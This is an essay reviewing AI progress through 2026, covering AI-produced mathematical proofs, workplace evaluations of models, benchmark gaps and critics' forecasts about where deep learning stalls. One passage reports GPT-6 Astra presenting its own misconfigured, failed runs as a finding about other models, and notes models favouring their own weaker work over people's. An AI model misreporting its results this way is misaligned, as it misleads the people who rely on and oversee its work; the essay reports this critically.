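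Search still played a part. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result took about three hours of ordinary computing for a ChatGPT subscriber, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. A 60-page paper has perhaps 50,000 tokens, so the model wrote between 20 and 400 times as much text as ended up in the paper. Most of that must have been exploration, checking and dead ends. The zeta result didn't come from this standard procedure and probably took much more computing. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the attempts for only ten of the results, so it is hard to know how the search went for the others.

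Much of the material in the proof came from earlier human work. The zeta paper proves a new sieve, which is a technique for counting numbers with particular properties, but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Experts had not expected anyone to get such a result by combining them. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without proving the full Riemann hypothesis. This resembles, on a much larger scale, the small RL experiments in which models learned to combine familiar steps in new ways. It is hard to see how a model could do this just by recalling similar proofs.

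A computer-checked proof can still prove the wrong thing. Lean guarantees that the proof proves the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement expresses what mathematicians meant. That is easy for the zeta result, because the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Few problems outside mathematics can be stated so briefly and completely.

### Work without an answer key

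Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Its researchers graded the output by the standard they would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. This was not enough for Epoch to accept the work, because a person could safely hand over a task only if the model met every requirement.

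The 65 per cent figure also overstates how close the models came, since they may have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. Given many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 made a chart too crowded to communicate much, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

GPT-6 Astra made the most revealing mistake while running a small experiment on other models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. It had the evidence and the calculation was simple, but it apparently didn't check whether its own set-up was at fault, which is one of the first things an experienced researcher would do.

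In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although they roughly tie on the index. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

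OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November with the same main title as the September report, uses data from real-world work to estimate how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help in October. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the figure was 46%. Success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

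In September, OpenAI had announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two claims are compatible, because a system can sometimes complete a three-day task and still fail at half the tasks that take an afternoon. According to the September report, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

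Benchmarks make models look much more capable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. On 1 September, benchmark scores implied that the best model could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability, while OpenAI's data implied about 12 minutes and Google's about 9. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the benchmark-based ones were still 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

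This gap somewhat understates what the models can do, because people may give an agent an impossible or badly described task, which nobody would put in a benchmark. The benchmark figure of 26.7 hours was also converted from index scores rather than measured directly. But many of the tasks would have to be impossible to account for a factor of 33.

### How far checkability explains the split

The usual explanation is that models do well where a program can check the answer. RL needs a checker in training, search needs one to sort good attempts from bad, and mathematics has an excellent one. The Epoch results fit this fairly well, since Hong, Burnham and Bye found that models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that require judgement. Naam points out that benchmarks also favour tasks that can be graded automatically, so progress is easiest to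 see where it is fastest.

However, some tasks that are easy to check are still hard for models. In WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine learning problems, a program scores the code that models submit. Epoch AI found that this was the only one of the four measures it examined where progress didn't speed up when reasoning models arrived. Models get only five attempts and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on such conditions. Developers can train models on a task that has a checker, but they still have to do that training.

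Differences between companies suggest the same thing. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Programs can check answers in both fields, so checkability can't explain why each model leads in one. The likely reason is that the two companies trained their models on different things.

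OpenAI's success rates also fit poorly with the simple version of the theory. Engineers can test the code that serves a model fairly easily by running it and measuring its speed and errors, yet agents succeeded at writing it only a quarter of the time. They did much better at monitoring training runs, where it can take some judgement to decide whether a strange curve signals a problem. How much an agent has to know may explain these results better, since serving code has to work with many other parts of a large private system, while monitoring a run is narrower and more repetitive.

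I think checkability explains a good deal, if we count checks during the work as well as checks of the final answer. A model searching for a proof can try a lemma, find that it fails and try something else. A model designing a chart can also make 20 versions, but it has to choose between them, and Epoch AI found that models prefer their own work to better human work. Extra attempts help little when the model judges them this poorly. This would help explain why models on research tasks settled for their first attempt, although habits from training could have the same effect.

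Part of the contrast comes from how we measure success. OpenAI's model got no publishable result on more than 90% of the 4,000 problems it tried, but it was still a historic success because one correct proof is valuable and the failures did little harm. A system that succeeds on 46% of research tasks is less useful than its higher success rate suggests, because someone has to read each piece of work to find out whether it is in the failing 54%. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the job, a system that is right about half the time saves very little work.

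Models can evidently get better at open-ended work, even without a perfect checker. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now use AI for part of that work. Claude's best average rose from 65% in October to 82% in November with the release of Fable 5.2, though one month is too short to establish a trend and the two rounds may not be strictly comparable.

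## Forecasts: where researchers expect the approach to stall

Researchers who expect deep learning to stall usually think that learning to predict human text leaves out something intelligence needs, no matter how much text there is or how well a model predicts it. They disagree about what is missing. Several have named specific things that models would be unable to do, and some of those predictions are now old enough to check.

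### Symbols and rules

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods. In November 2012 he wrote that deep learning lacked ways to represent causes and any obvious way to perform logical inferences, and that it would probably handle abstract ideas such as "sibling" poorly. He reprinted the statement in a 2018 essay for Nautilus and stood by it.

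Marcus thinks deep learning lacks something close to explicit inference. A rule such as x = y + 2 works for any value of y, including values nobody has tried, but he argued that ordinary networks need large samples just to approximate such rules.

Gary Marcus's best-known forecast, the 2022 Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, added that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which he considers different from comprehension, and that they are only observed trends that might end. He also cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one.

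Later research supports part of Marcus's argument. McCoy and colleagues found that a language model combines words with roles, which is close to attaching values to variables, an ability Marcus considers essential. In 2018 he allowed that a network might implement symbols this way. But he also called deep learning the wrong tool for most of cognition and wanted engineers to combine it with symbolic machinery, whereas this model developed its structure in training.

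Marcus has been cautious about the proofs of 2026. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that the system behind OpenAI's October results could be a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. He wrote that it could instead be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data, with no value outside fields where a program can check the answers. In November, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he called that proof "genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, had guided the work for months.

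The objection about human guidance is weaker for the October results, since most of them came from one standard procedure that OpenAI ran on thousands of problems. His point about Lean is stronger, because Lean is a symbolic proof checker, and a network that depends on one is close to the hybrid he has long recommended.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how well a symbolic program performs without a neural network. It scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The best language models now score above 95%, so the symbolic program's main advantage is how little computation it needs.

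Marcus told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, and no achievement short of AGI can refute that claim. A bet he offered Elon Musk that year is easier to check. It lists five things Marcus expected AI to be unable to do in 2029, and he would lose if AI could do three of them. Models can already often do one of the five, which is converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. Another is cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen.

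### World models and search

Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, thinks the problem is language models in particular. He argues that an intelligent system needs a world model, a network that predicts in abstract terms what would follow from each possible action. The system could then search for a series of actions that leads to its goal.

LeCun doubts that a model can learn how the physical world works from text. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. The 32 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, contain about the same amount of data, at about 4 bytes each. Nearly all of the child's data is about the physical world. But the byte count overstates how much the child can learn from it, because each moment of vision looks much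 like the one before.

In January 2022, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering what happens to the object. People rarely state the fact, but knowing it helps predict many things they write about tables, trays and moving trains.

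At Davos in January 2025, he also predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current kind as the central component of an AI system. He would be wrong if the leading systems, including those that control robots, still had such a model at their core in January 2030.

In autumn 2026 LeCun praised an article by Thore Graepel, a co-creator of the Go program AlphaGo. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) describes the article and the argument that followed. Graepel's example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The network trained on human games gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it because a separate search through thousands of possible continuations found that it led to a better position.

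Graepel thinks language models have only the first half of this design, since a chain of thought comes from the same next-token prediction as everything else. He complains that a model has no inspectable record of its current beliefs, doesn't separate what it knows from how it uses that knowledge, and often invents explanations afterwards. The computer scientist David Duvenaud replied that all three are true of people. Graepel answered that people reason much better with pen and paper and a strict method. Duvenaud said that, in that case, giving language models similar tools should be enough.

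Duvenaud's suggestion has already worked on a small scale. The agents that Frieder built for ARC-AGI-3 kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, much like the record of beliefs that Graepel wants. A model can also search within its chain of thought by trying one line of reasoning, abandoning it and trying another. But no independent judge evaluates each line, and models are poor judges of their own open-ended work.

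Graepel also asked a critic three questions that could serve as a test. Are language models reliable where nobody can verify their answers? Have they produced a powerful new scientific theory? Would you let one decide your medical treatment? The critic admitted the answer was "not yet", but blamed current RL methods rather than the models' architecture.

### Experience instead of records

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that progress from human data was slowing because developers had used, or soon would use, most of the good sources. Human data also can't contain discoveries that nobody has made. A system trained 300 years ago to imitate human reasoning, for example, would have explained the world with Newtonian mechanics and had no way to get beyond it.

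They proposed that AI instead learn mainly from the results of its own actions. They cited AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Outside mathematics, they suggested rewards based on measurements such as a person's heart rate or exam results.

Silver and Sutton's forecast looks like the most accurate of the critical ones so far. RL produced much of the gain in ability between 2024 and 2025, and models now prove theorems that nobody had recorded. Their claim that human data was running out looks less accurate, given how quickly OpenAI's models improved at prediction in 2026. Nearly all the successful RL also started from a model already trained on human text. Sutton goes further than the joint essay and expects systems that learn from experience to replace language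 models altogether.

Their proposal will be harder to carry out where results arrive slowly. A program can check a proof in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a new way of teaching reading works. If RL keeps improving models in mathematics and code but not in areas with slow results, experience will be a narrower solution than they expected.

### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, helped to popularise scaling. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the results of scaling had levelled off and that the field was back in an "age of wonder and discovery" (Taipei Times, 2024). OpenAI's loss stayed roughly level for about 15 months, then began to fall quickly in early 2026. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, so new discoveries may well have caused this fall.

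A year later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and has the better career. He added that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to develop a system that learns as well as a person.

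François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His 2024 claim that models fail when they encounter novelty has not held up well. When o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1, he proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Whether AGI has arrived by that standard is still an open question, but each ARC test has lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 lasted 16 months and ARC-AGI-3 lasted six months.

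These results concern what a model can learn while working on a problem. Sutskever's complaint also covers a model's initial training, which still takes more than 100,000 times as much language as a child needs. A model that became fluent and competent from as little language as a child needs would refute that part of his argument, but nobody appears to have built one.

### Communities that invent concepts

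The sociologist Harry Collins has spent decades studying how scientists reach agreement. In September 2026, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, he argued in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that such successes have little to do with the hardest part of science.

Collins begins with BACON, a program from the 1980s that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide which observations to trust and what would count as a result. Collins thinks computers can surpass people in closed problems, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed, such as Go, mathematics and predicting protein structures. He expects trouble when scientists haven't yet agreed on what they are looking at.

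This follows from his view that intelligence belongs to groups more than to brains. No individual controls how English changes, and nobody spoke it before there were groups of English speakers. A scientist learns a specialism by living among its members and talking with them, and together they invent words for problems that nobody foresaw. Language models imitate established ways of speaking extremely well because they learn from text that groups have already written, but a new field doesn't have that text yet.

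The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede make a related complaint about the Riemann proof, which runs to about 250,000 pages by Marcus's count. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that people should be able to share and understand a proof. This is a claim about what mathematics is for, so it doesn't count against the theorem's truth or the system's ability to establish it.

Collins already accepts that AI can solve closed problems, so more theorems proved by AI won't refute him. A better test would be whether a scientific community adopts a concept that an AI proposed, or changes what it counts as evidence because of an AI's argument. Some evidence already supports him, since GPT-6 Astra got the kind of decision he describes wrong when it presented its own failed runs as a finding about other models. But he doesn't show that an AI could never take part in a research group,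 and agents that work beside scientists every day may pick up their habits.

### What groups of experts expect

In early 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers about the future of the field. About two thirds of the 475 respondents were academics. One question asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

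The question's wording makes the 76% figure hard to interpret. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only about six months earlier, so some respondents may have counted reinforcement learning on chains of thought as a current approach, while others may have had only larger pretraining runs in mind. Some of the 76% may therefore have expected the approach developers actually took to succeed. Respondents also chose to take part, so they may not represent the field.

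Every five years, a panel of experts for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) answers a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with the previous panel's. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 12-member 2026 panel, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, concluded that new, high-quality data for scaling is running short and that the computing power for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

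The panel's forecast about algorithms and reasoning fits what happened in 2026, but the concern about cost needs some qualification. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, then 10²⁶ operations, more than Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 models, cost about $140 million. Yet *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report that developing the Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion. If both figures are roughly right, little of that money went to the final training runs, and most went to other work, such as experiments and RL.

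One of the panel's 12 main conclusions is that few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

### The case for faster progress

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects rapid progress rather than a stall. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, every author thinks AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027, unless there is a large deliberate slowdown. Just before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at practically everything before 2028.

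The forecasters are counting on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting models speed it up further. AI researchers might then find whatever ingredient the critics think is missing. Pachocki has a similar hope for training algorithms, and according to Lorica, he thinks a burst of breakthroughs could come as early as 2027. The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already helping at one company, and outsiders can't check most of the data behind such estimates.

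Naam compared the original *AI 2027* scenario with companies' records of real work. At 80% reliability, the scenario had AI completing tasks 111 times as long as OpenAI's data showed and 114 times as long as Google's. These ratios are about three times those he found for estimates based on benchmark scores. The new forecast will be easy to judge because its main date is about a year away.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a third position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep growing fast, but think the effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital with a better diagnostic system still has to test it, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The AI100 panel's remark that AI is "not yet paying its way" fits this view. The view would be wrong if whole industries reorganised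 themselves within a year or two of getting a capable system.

### What became of the named failures

Marcus's 2022 essay gives an example of GPT-3's poor common sense. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave it a story in which a thirsty person with a cold accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies. The table compares this and other named failures with what happened later.

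| Failure | Critic | Later result | What probably made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a moving table | LeCun, 2022 | Chatbots soon answered correctly | Mostly more pretraining |
| The harmless grape juice | Marcus, 2022 | Current models handle such stories easily | Pretraining, then training to follow instructions |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | Chollet, 2024 | Close to the maximum on three ARC tests | RL, longer reasoning and saved notes |
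| Logical inference | Marcus, 2012 | New proofs of famous conjectures | RL, search and proof checkers |
| Causes and effects | Marcus, 2012 | Agents can find the rules of simple games by experiment | RL and the ability to act |
| Reliability in unusual situations | Marcus, 2022 | Still a problem in real work | |
| Deciding what counts as data | Collins, 2026 | Still a problem in research tasks | |

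The first two rows call for some caution, because once a critic publishes a failure, the question and the right answer can enter the next model's training data. This can explain success on the original wording, but it can hardly explain success on the many variations people have tried since.

More pretraining mostly fixed the gaps in models' knowledge, but improving their weak inference took reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer. Critics were therefore largely right that scaling up pretraining would not be enough, though those who expected progress to require an entirely different kind of model have been wrong so far, since the successful systems are still built on language models.

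Optimists have made bad forecasts too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Nautilus noted in 2022 that no radiologists had been replaced. Hinton may have underestimated how much of their job involves work other than reading images.

### Why forecasts reveal little about mechanisms

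In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner in November 2026 where someone asked whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things any more, and woke up the next morning to news of the proof.

A surprise like this can be weak evidence about how the technology works. Suppose one researcher thinks networks lack symbols and gives such a proof a 1% chance of appearing in 2026. Another thinks they only need more training and gives it a 2% chance. By Bayes' rule, the proof only doubles the odds in favour of the second view. To tell which view is right, we would need an event that is likely under one and very unlikely under the other.

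Most forecasts also mix ideas about mechanisms with guesses about money and effort. Marcus has predicted since 2023 that generative AI would disappoint financially, and he admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. We couldn't learn from either the long boom or a crash whether networks can represent a rule. A forecaster can also predict the date of a delay correctly for the wrong reason, for example by expecting a data shortage when the cause is a chip shortage.

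Survey respondents also aren't independent. If 300 researchers doubt scaling because they have read the same few critiques, their answers add little to those critiques. Several of the best-known forecasters also have a stake in the outcome. LeCun, Graepel and Sutskever have each started a company to build what they say is missing, while OpenAI and Anthropic raise money on the expectation that progress will continue. They may all be sincere, but we learn more about mechanisms from their reasons, and from experiments that test those reasons, than from the dates they predict.
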